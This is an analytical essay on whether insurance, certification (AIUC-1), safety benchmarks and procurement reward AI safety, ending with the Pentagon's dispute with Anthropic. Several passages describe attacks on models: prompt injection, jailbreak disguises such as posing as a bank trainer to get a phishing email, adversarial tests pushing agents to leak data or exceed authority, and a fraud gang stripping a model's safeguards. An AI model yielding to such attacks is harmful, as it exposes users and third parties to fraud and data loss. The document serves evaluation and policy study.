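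Self-insurance has mixed effects on safety. A developer that pays for its own accidents has a stronger reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays, at least until the losses exceed what it owns. But a self-insured developer has no underwriter inspecting its work and pays no premium that a better safety rating could lower. For the largest risks, a better rating therefore brings almost no financial reward through insurance.

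Insurers sell smaller policies to major developers, partly as reassurance for regulators and investors. Such a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and staked money on its judgement. The insurer probably looks more closely when it could lose more. If it has a 1% chance of paying out a $50 million limit, its expected loss is $500,000, so it won't spend several million dollars examining a developer, even one whose failure could cost the public billions.

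The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors and officers for the consequences of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the voluntary White House accord. This would give executives a personal reason to act on such reports, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

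### How well cybersecurity ratings predict losses

Cybersecurity has had similar ratings for more than a decade, and researchers have tested whether they predict harm. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan the internet-facing parts of an organisation's network for problems such as outdated software and infected machines. They sell the scores to insurers, among others.

The best-known academic test is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues. They collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks, covering poor configuration and malicious traffic such as spam. They also gathered more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents, using some to train a statistical model and others to test it. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

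Such a model could be useful to an insurer, even though most of its warnings would be false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 clients will have a breach next year. The model would flag 180 of them, along with 980 clients that won't have one. A flagged client would have about a 16% chance of a breach, compared with 0.2% for the rest. But the study could only use incidents that became public, so the model may partly predict which organisations get caught or report themselves. Mingyan Liu, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded a company that sold such predictions.

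A second study by some of the same researchers, *Risky Business* (Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2016), tried to predict data breaches from public business details, such as an organisation's sector and the popularity of its website, without scanning its security. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that were breached and 11% of those that weren't. The two studies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a security score could appear to predict breaches largely because it reflects the kind of organisation being rated. An insurer already knows its client's sector and size, so it should pay for a score only if the score adds to that knowledge.

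Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, had better evidence on losses. In 2022 it compared Bitsight's data on about 365,000 organisations with its own records of cyber incidents. It found that 14 of Bitsight's measures, including the overall rating, had a statistically significant correlation with incidents.

In a sample that large, a statistically significant correlation can still be too small to matter to an insurer. If half the organisations had a 2.0% incident rate and the other half 2.1%, the difference would be statistically significant, but on a $5 million claim it would justify a premium difference of only $5,000. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the result, since Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance and advice.

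In another study, *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about a sixth as likely to have a cyber incident as those that didn't. Requiring a second form of identification at login helped much less, and only when organisations used it for all their important systems and data. A question about whether a company had this safeguard would have given credit for partial use, which did little good. The secure settings may not have caused the whole difference, because organisations that apply them are probably careful in other ways too.

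AI safety raters can't copy these studies directly, because the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies, compared with hundreds of thousands in Bitsight's data. They also often have to rely on what a developer writes, whereas cybersecurity raters can observe some weaknesses themselves.

Insurers could compensate for the small number of developers by recording which model was involved in each client's claim. Suppose two developers' models are each used by 5,000 clients, and one group makes 50 claims in a year while the other makes 75. If the claims were independent, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. After adjusting for how clients used the models, insurers could check whether the developer with fewer claims also had the better grade. The test would still miss harm that leads to no claim, such as the fraud against Larkfield's pensioners.

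## AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a Californian start-up, tests AI agents, certifies those that meet its standard, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for them. Its tests give insurers more direct evidence about an AI product than a grade for the model's developer does. AIUC-1 is the clearest case so far of insurers acting on an outside judgement of AI safety, although most accounts of it come from AIUC, its partners and its customers.

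AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire, and another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, so AIUC could certify agents that run on a model in which one of its investors has a stake. By September 2026 AIUC had raised another $40 million, the business adviser Mark Neely (2026) wrote in *AIUC $40m*.

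### How AIUC certifies an agent

AIUC-1 contains about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. The number can change because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing.

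AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, illustrates the requirements with an agent that might pay a refund without permission. The agent's owner has to show that it can use only approved tools, has a limit on its transactions, and records what it does. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The owner can also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but this is optional.

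Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The main steps are:

1. Scope: the company chooses which agent to certify and lists the tools and data that the agent uses.
2. Written controls: the company gathers legal, operational and technical documents to show that it meets the requirements.
3. Adversarial testing: AIUC puts the agent through about 5,000 scenarios that try to make it invent facts, leak data or take forbidden actions. AI systems help to run and analyse the tests, and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.
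4. Outside audit: an auditor approved by AIUC collects evidence and writes a report. Schellman (2026), an American compliance firm, was the first to win approval. The British standards body BSI also offers audits, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.
5. Certificate: AIUC issues a certificate that lasts 12 months.
6. Renewal: AIUC retests the agent every quarter, and the company needs a new audit every year.

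AIUC-1's adversarial tests have an advantage over the ratings of the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI because a company can't pass the tests by writing better policies.

But some requirements may not involve a test. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements on safety and society, but Mindgard lists safety among the areas that require adversarial testing. Both could be right if only some safety requirements include a test, so a buyer would need to read the audit report to find out which.

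AIUC has not published a procedure or grace period for agents that fail a quarterly test, according to Mindgard. If AIUC gave a company six months to fix a fault, buyers could rely during that time on a certificate for an agent that had failed its latest test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs sells synthetic voices and voice agents, which businesses use for customer support, sales and scheduling. In February 2026 it became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from invented information, data leaks and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

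ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and says the results confirmed the agents' robustness. It doesn't say how many tests the agents failed.

Even an agent that passed every test could still fail many times in use. If an agent passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 3 ÷ n, or about 0.05% for 5,835 tests. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If each had ten conversations a day that were as difficult as the tests, a failure rate of 0.05% would mean about 15,000 failures a day.

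Ordinary callers are much less hostile than the tests, so the real number should be far lower. But the tests aren't fully independent because, as Mindgard explains, the scenarios include many versions of the same attack. An agent that resists 500 versions of one attack may still fail against a new kind.

The three million agents also differ, since each business gives its agent its own instructions, tools and data. AIUC argues that an assessment should cover this whole configuration. ElevenLabs tells customers that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, which implies that customers have to complete the rest. Yet AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says the policy can cover the actions of agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. A customer should check whether the policy covers an agent that isn't yet certified.

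ElevenLabs also gave technical advice on the standard, according to Mindgard. AIUC needs advice from companies that build agents, but a company that helps design a test will find it easier to pass.

### What the certificate does for cover and price

At its launch, AIUC advertised policies covering up to $50 million in losses and backed by unnamed insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the policy's limit or premium.

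A $50 million limit would probably be enough for most of the accidents that AIUC describes, such as a sales agent exposing customers' personal details. But Neely explains why AIUC exists with the example of a $20 coding agent that causes $200 million of damage, and the limit would cover only a quarter of that. TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects insurers to use catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens, for the largest risks, and the government to remain the insurer of last resort.

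The evidence suggests that the certificate helps companies get cover. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist says that insurers are offering AI-specific cover to certified companies. There is less evidence that companies with safer agents pay lower premiums. Kvist compared certification to airbags, which get drivers a better rate, and Goldman reported his view that agents that pass "could get better terms". The certificate is pass-fail, but the test score also affects the policy, according to TBPN Digest. Premiums aren't published, so outsiders can't tell how much the score affects them.

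If insurers charge less for better test scores, a company has a financial reason to keep improving its agent after it passes. Suppose an agent can fail up to 5% of the tests and still get a certificate, and Larkfield's agent fails 4% while a competitor's fails 1%. If insurers charge both companies the same premium, Larkfield saves nothing on insurance by reducing its failures to 1%.

Insurers would struggle to set such premiums accurately today. In an actuaries' magazine article, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li writes that the pricing of this risk "remains unsettled", partly because agents leave thin records and don't always behave the same way. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data.

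Neely is more confident, arguing that premiums will discipline companies faster than any governance framework and that companies can't deploy an agent nobody will insure. But ElevenLabs' platform already powered more than three million agents when the company announced the first policy, so businesses were evidently willing to use them without insurance.

### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to Zeltser, security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC makes its tests easier, more companies will pass and it will have more potential insurance customers.

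Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which were also paid for by the party seeking the rating. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another, so a strict agency risked losing its fee. Zeltser writes that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings.

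The parallel is closest for AIUC's auditors, because the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, so one known for finding problems may lose clients. Zeltser says promises of a "fast and easy" process have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, which many software companies use to reassure buyers about security. In Schellman's announcement, Dattani says the partnership makes certification "faster and more efficient", though a fast audit can still be a good one.

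AIUC itself faces less of this pressure, because a company that fails can't get an AIUC-1 certificate from anyone else. But certification is voluntary, so the company can go without it. The company may also be able to choose an easier standard in future, as Mindgard expects competing standards to appear.

Kvist prefers a comparison with cars, and told Goldman that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies". But insurers, who pay for crashes, fund the best-known such body in America, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, while AIUC depends on business from the companies whose agents it tests.

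### How much AIUC loses when an agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid a large share of the claims, because the credit rating agencies had no such exposure. They did not have to repay investors when a highly rated security defaulted.

Traditional insurers hold the risk on AIUC's policies, according to TBPN Digest. Mindgard, citing unspecified media reports, says that AIUC designs and prices the policies and takes a commission, while a partner insurer pays the claims. It says Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, has been named as one partner. AIUC may also earn a contingent commission, a bonus that depends on how low the claims are, so a large claim might cost AIUC that bonus.

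The terms are not public, but an example shows how far the two companies' interests could diverge. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million claim in a year, and the premium is $1 million. AIUC would keep $200,000 as commission and get another $50,000 if there were no claim.

- AIUC expects to earn $200,000 + 0.9 × $50,000 = $245,000, before its own costs.
- The insurer receives $800,000. It expects to pay $1 million in claims and $45,000 in bonuses, so it expects to lose $245,000.

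AIUC would gain from approving an agent that loses the insurer money. If the claim happened, AIUC would miss out on $50,000, or 0.5% of the loss. AIUC would have to pay about a quarter of every claim itself to cancel out its expected gain.

Companies can also get the certificate without buying the insurance. If an agent with a certificate but no policy harms someone, AIUC has no commission at stake, although its reputation may suffer.

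The founders could make a better argument: AIUC depends on insurers, who could demand tougher tests or leave if certified agents caused many claims. Without insurers, AIUC would have no policies to sell. Insurers also have the money and expertise to examine its methods. This check is real but could take years to work, because a few years without claims are little evidence that the tests are strict enough. Before 2008, many investors in mortgage securities relied on the ratings even though their own money was at risk.

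AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing what share of each claim it pays. If that share were substantial, its certificates would deserve more trust.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to a particular agent. Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so companies have a lot of freedom over what to submit. A company could certify its simplest agent and advertise the badge while selling a riskier one. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

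The certificate also reveals little about the developer of the model inside the agent. AIUC points out that testing a model alone can't show whether an agent built on it has appropriate controls. Tests of a refund agent also can't show whether the model's developer protects the model from theft, checks whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, or listens to employees who raise concerns. An agent that runs on a model from xAI, which has an F from the Future of Life Institute, could in principle earn the same certificate as one that runs on a model from Anthropic.

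Certifying every business that used Larkfield's model would not have made the pensioners any safer. The gang ran the model on its own machines, so it had no reason to seek a certificate or buy insurance. A hospital with a certified agent built on Larkfield's model could have kept its certificate throughout the fraud.

A developer may also update the model an agent runs on after the agent has passed. AIUC recommends a new assessment of whatever the new version affects. If a certified company waited for the next quarterly test instead, its agent could run for up to three months on a model version that AIUC had never tested in that agent.

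AIUC-1 could still put some pressure on model developers. If agents built on one model kept failing, the companies that make the agents might switch to another model. The developer would then have a reason to fix the faults that AIUC tests for, such as leaking data, but no new reason to improve its security against theft or its plans for more dangerous models.

### Whether certified agents cause less harm

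It is unclear whether any certified agent has led to an insurance claim or lost its certificate. ElevenLabs announced its certificate in February 2026, so the earliest annual renewals should fall due around early 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register already describes AIUC-1 in at least one entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, for a sales coaching product. Researchers may be able to spot lapses by saving a copy of the register each month and checking which certificates disappear, though this would not show why they disappeared.

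AIUC-1 is easier to test for predictive validity than the ratings of developers, because AIUC could eventually certify thousands of agents and insurers will record the claims. Comparing certified agents with uncertified ones would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. A fairer study would check whether certified agents with better test scores later had fewer claims than other certified agents for the same amount of use.

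AIUC has the scores and its partner insurers have the claims, but neither has much commercial reason to publish a disappointing result. Claims data would also leave out accidents that a company paid for with its own money or caught in time. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses the same way, recording the source of each failure, its consequences and the control that limited the loss. If institutions shared those records with researchers, the researchers could compare certified agents' failures without waiting for claims.

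## Company buyers: model catalogues, benchmarks and questionnaires

A company that wants to build a chatbot or an agent can choose a model from an online catalogue, which may show a safety score beside the price. Buyers can therefore see the score while they are choosing, as diners in Los Angeles can with the hygiene grades in restaurant windows.

### Where safety enters a purchase

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts letters to patients. It draws up a shortlist, sends the suppliers a security questionnaire, checks the legal terms, runs a pilot and signs a contract.

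The hospital will probably start its shortlist with the most capable models it can afford. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a well-known ranking that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None is a safety test. The closest is AA-Omniscience, which Stanford HAI groups with tests of factual accuracy. The hospital would see a safety score at this step only if it shopped somewhere that displays one, such as Microsoft's catalogue.

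Security staff use the questionnaire to ask about risks to the hospital itself. GLACIS, a vendor with its own AI security questionnaire, says such questionnaires draw on frameworks such as a catalogue of real attacks on AI systems, the US government's AI risk framework, and a list of ten security risks. The first risk on that list is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to hijack the model that reads it.

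Buyers could also use a developer's safety grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's grades as more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products. It advises purchasing teams to request current test results, independent testing, plans for handling incidents, and explanations for any important change to a safety commitment. Four of the graded companies would have to explain why they had weakened their pause pledges to meet the last request. eWeek doesn't report that any buyers follow this advice.

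A buyer may get fewer legal assurances from a catalogue than it assumes. Microsoft has used its own responsible AI standards to evaluate the models it sells directly. It has not evaluated the others in its catalogue, including Anthropic's, and its terms class them as non-Microsoft products. A hospital that chose Anthropic, the top-ranked developer in the safety index, would therefore get a model that Microsoft had not evaluated.

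In the pilot, staff try the shortlisted models on the hospital's own letters. Microsoft recommends testing on the customer's own data because its leaderboards use public datasets. A pilot is good at finding common faults, but even if 300 letters contained no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 bad letters out of 100,000 a year. The pilot also does not test whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent.

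The contract then settles the price, the limits on use and the handling of patients' data. Data protection has a legal force that safety ratings lack. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 60% of organisations said that the European Union's data protection law influenced how they use AI responsibly, and 36% said the same of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. That standard covers a supplier's procedures. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, points out that it doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable. Benchmark scores could provide those measurements.

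### Microsoft's safety leaderboards

Microsoft added safety leaderboards to its model catalogue in June 2025. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a ranking of the safest models and a chart that plots safety against quality. A buyer can use the chart to find the safest model of a given quality, or the highest-quality model that meets a minimum safety level. Liu expects developers, compliance teams and governance staff to use the leaderboards, but gives no example of a customer choosing a model this way.

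The main ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They cover cybercrime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment, copyright violations and other illegal or harmful acts. Microsoft sends each request to the model as it stands, and HarmBench's automated judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The score is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ requests

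A lower rate is better. The rate's name is misleading, because Microsoft uses no attacks. It doesn't disguise the request, invent a role for the model to play or try again after a refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes that the original test used 16 attack methods on the requests. A model that refuses a direct request for a phishing email may write one for a user who claims to be training bank staff.

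Microsoft also turns off its own content filters for this test. That makes sense for comparing models, but a hospital would probably leave the filters on, so its product might block more than the score suggests. The test includes no attacks, which makes models look safer than they would be with hostile users, and the score doesn't show whether this outweighs the effect of turning off the filters.

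The method page contains no scores for individual models, and a limited search found no copy of the rankings outside the catalogue. The closest public results come from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that also runs HarmBench with direct requests. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 across the suite. Stanford AIMS Lab marks this version of HarmBench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models from each other.

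Small gaps between such models mean little. The Stanford version has 400 requests, so a model with 8 harmful answers has a rate of 2% and one with 12 has 3%. The second would rank lower because of four answers, and a slightly different choice of requests could reverse the order.

Two of Microsoft's other leaderboards measure capabilities rather than refusal. ToxiGen tests whether a model can detect hate speech, including the implicit kind, but a model that can do this might still write hate speech on request. WMDP uses questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, so a higher score is worse for safety.

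Microsoft warns that no single public benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that benchmark results can overestimate or underestimate safety in real use.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, the benchmark from MLCommons, is harder to prepare for. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts for each language. It published half of them for practice and keeps the other 12,000 secret for the official test. The prompts imitate users who have bad intentions or are vulnerable, and cover 12 hazards, from child sexual exploitation and suicide to defamation and unqualified medical advice. A group of AI models tuned for the job judges whether each answer breaks MLCommons' written rules.

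MLCommons then compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference system, which combines the results of the two best-performing small open models. The table combines the grading scale with the results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

| Grade | Bad answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | fewer than 0.1% of answers | none |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times the reference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
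| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with moderation |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without added moderation |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference | OLMo 7b |

These are 2024 models, and a limited search found no grades for the leading models of 2026. A hospital choosing a model today would learn little from the table about its options.

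The grades are also broad. If the reference system gives bad answers to 2% of the prompts, a system graded Good could give anywhere from 120 to 360 bad answers in the official test. Because the scale is relative, a model's grade could also fall without the model changing. A model that gives bad answers 1.6% of the time would be Good against the 2% reference, but Fair if better small models brought the reference down to 1%.

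Mistral's two models each have two grades: Fair on their own, and Good with moderation software that checks their output. MLCommons tells buyers to look up the grade for the configuration they plan to use. Even careful readers can misreport the grades. Stanford HAI lists Mistral Large with outside safeguards as Very Good, one grade higher than MLCommons' own table does.

The official test allows only one question and one answer, so it would miss unsafe answers that a user gets only after an hour of persistent prompting. MLCommons has a separate draft test that uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that some systems fell by a full grade or more on this test. A buyer would probably want to see this result more than any other, but MLCommons is withholding the models' names while it develops the test.

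MLCommons wants companies to use its grades in purchasing. In *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, it presents them as ready for organisations to use in decisions. In February 2026 it announced plans for a simple risk label to support procurement, and invited companies to start referring to its benchmarks when assessing suppliers. The announcement names no company that had done so. Google and Microsoft both back the programme and have models in the table, so buyers should want to know who controls the thresholds.

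The programme will also offer developers practice tests so they can tune a model before its official test. Practice could make models safer or only better at this test. Keeping the official prompts secret reduces that risk but can't remove it, since the practice prompts cover the same hazards.

### Why a refusal rate is not a record of conduct

Both scores mainly measure how often a model avoids giving harmful answers. A developer's conduct includes much more, such as whether it protects the model from theft, delays a release when tests go badly, or acts when its staff report a dangerous user. xAI could therefore match or beat Google DeepMind on the safety benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and still fail overall.

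Larkfield could top Microsoft's leaderboard if its model refused every request in HarmBench. Such refusals did not protect the pensioners, because the gang that defrauded them removed the model's safeguards before using it. Conversely, a developer might build a model that answers questions about dangerous viruses and give it only to vetted laboratories. The developer's conduct might be excellent even though the model's refusal rate would be very low.

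The model with the highest refusal rate may also not be the best one for the buyer. A hospital, for example, needs a model that will discuss overdoses with a nurse. Some benchmarks therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and count refusing them as a failure.

The hardest requests have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In October 2026 Scale AI and the US government's AI standards centre released DualChem, a set of 600 such questions about chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. HarmBench would not reveal this weakness because its requests are openly harmful.

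Scale's head of policy also warned that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test but not the skill behind it. Microsoft's ranking is more exposed to this problem than AILuminate because it uses HarmBench, which is public. Scale sells evaluations and has a reason to promote private ones, but MLCommons also keeps test material private as a precaution.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

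A safety score adds little to a shortlist if it mostly repeats the capability ranking. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of test scores that best captures the differences between the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score.

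Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowing everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
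| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resisting attacks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured capability, although they were labelled as safety tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. This lets a company present a more powerful model as a safer one, which they called safetywashing.

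Microsoft's catalogue uses TruthfulQA for its leaderboard on groundedness, or truthfulness. If the 2024 result still holds, that leaderboard ranks models in largely the same order as the quality ranking. By contrast, a buyer who uses WMDP to pick the model with the least knowledge of dangerous subjects will tend to pick the weakest model.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful to the hospital. If more capable models really do repeat fewer medical myths, patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with what safety researchers should work on, and argued for problems that won't be solved just by making models more capable. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

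Their HarmBench result doesn't carry over to Microsoft's leaderboard, because they tested models under attack. *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that builds open models, gives better evidence on the questions themselves. Ai2 analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It used a method designed for exams, which estimates how hard each question is and which underlying abilities separate the models that get it right from those that don't. The analysis found two main abilities, which matched safety and general reasoning, even though Ai2 hadn't labelled the benchmarks in advance.

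HarmBench's standard requests tracked safety, as did those that give the model background information. Its copyright requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a famous song, tracked it much less closely. Microsoft combines all three groups in its overall ranking, so a buyer worried about violence or fraud would do better to check the separate leaderboards. WMDP tracked reasoning more than safety, as in the 2024 result, and so did BBQ, a social bias test in HELM Safety.

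Ai2's "safety" is only what the refusal tests have in common. The analysis shows that these tests measure something other than intelligence, but it doesn't compare the scores with real-world harm.

### Whether safety wins customers

Anthropic's S-1 presents the company's position on safety as a draw for business customers. Consistent with this, Anthropic has the best grade in the safety index and many business customers. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead largely to an early focus on selling to businesses, and Morningstar attributed its ability to charge high prices to its strength in coding and cybersecurity. All three explanations would lead to the same growth, so Anthropic's growth can't be used to tell which is right.

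Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform* reports on a survey of 820 AI platform decision-makers in the first half of 2026. Reliability, including invented facts, was a leading obstacle to adoption for 55% of organisations, and privacy and security for 53%. The main measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). A language model wrote the article and no editor reviewed it, so the figures need checking against the original survey. The reported obstacles are also to using AI at all, and may differ from the reasons for choosing one supplier over another.

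The survey supports Anthropic's claim if "safety" means that a model doesn't invent facts or leak data, but it gives no evidence that companies pay for a developer's plans to control very advanced AI.

Buyers also care about price. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that cost and trust matter to business customers, and that new usage limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's. It expects the company's pricing to harden after the listing. In June, Axios thought Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI expansion. If customers would leave for a stronger or cheaper model, a safety reputation can't be doing much to keep them, but these are analysts' expectations rather than records of customers switching.

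Cloud companies could test the claim with their own sales data. They could compare how many customers, if any, left xAI for other developers after its grade fell from D to F in July 2026 with how many left after a competitor cut its prices or released a better model. If customers moved after a price cut but not after the F, that would suggest safety grades are a weak selling point. The test would miss companies that had ruled out xAI long before the downgrade, so it would help to ask new customers which developers they had rejected and why.

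Data protection can also come from the catalogue's operator instead of the model's developer. Microsoft tells customers that it hosts its AI platforms entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to the companies that made the models. This promise is valuable to a hospital with patients' records, but it applies however careful the developer is, so the hospital has one less reason to choose a careful developer.

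Preventing a catastrophe is worth far less to any single buyer than to society. Suppose that a safer supplier costs a bank $20,000 more a year, and that the bank's choice lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in a hundred million. The expected benefit to everyone is $50,000, which justifies the extra cost. But if the bank would bear one hundred-thousandth of the loss, its own expected benefit is only 50 cents. The same bank might pay $20,000 to avoid a data leak that would cost it $1 million.

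This difference weakens MLCommons' comparison with crash tests for cars. MLCommons points out that five-star cars went from almost none of one large market to more than 86% of it after independent testing began. Buyers may have demanded safer cars, or manufacturers may have designed cars to pass the tests. Either way, buyers could use the stars to judge how well a car would protect their own families, whereas a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon mostly protects strangers.

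Some safeguards protect both the buyer and other people. A model that resists hidden instructions protects a hospital's records and is also harder for criminals to use against others. An agent that stays within its permissions won't delete its owner's files or break into another company's network. Developers can sell these safeguards even to companies that care only about themselves, so a rating that measured the safeguards well would be more likely to influence purchases than one that graded plans for superintelligence.

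## The Pentagon as a buyer: the dispute with Anthropic

No company is known to have chosen an AI supplier for its safety grade. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, treated a developer's safety policy as a reason to stop buying from it. The department excluded Anthropic, which has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

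### From contract to ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

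The order sets out how the relationship broke down:

- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two.
- **9 January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
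- **26 February:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, over an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

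Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why neither side gave way

Michael argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that forbids military uses. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked in a November CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. But Anthropic had allowed weapons development and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

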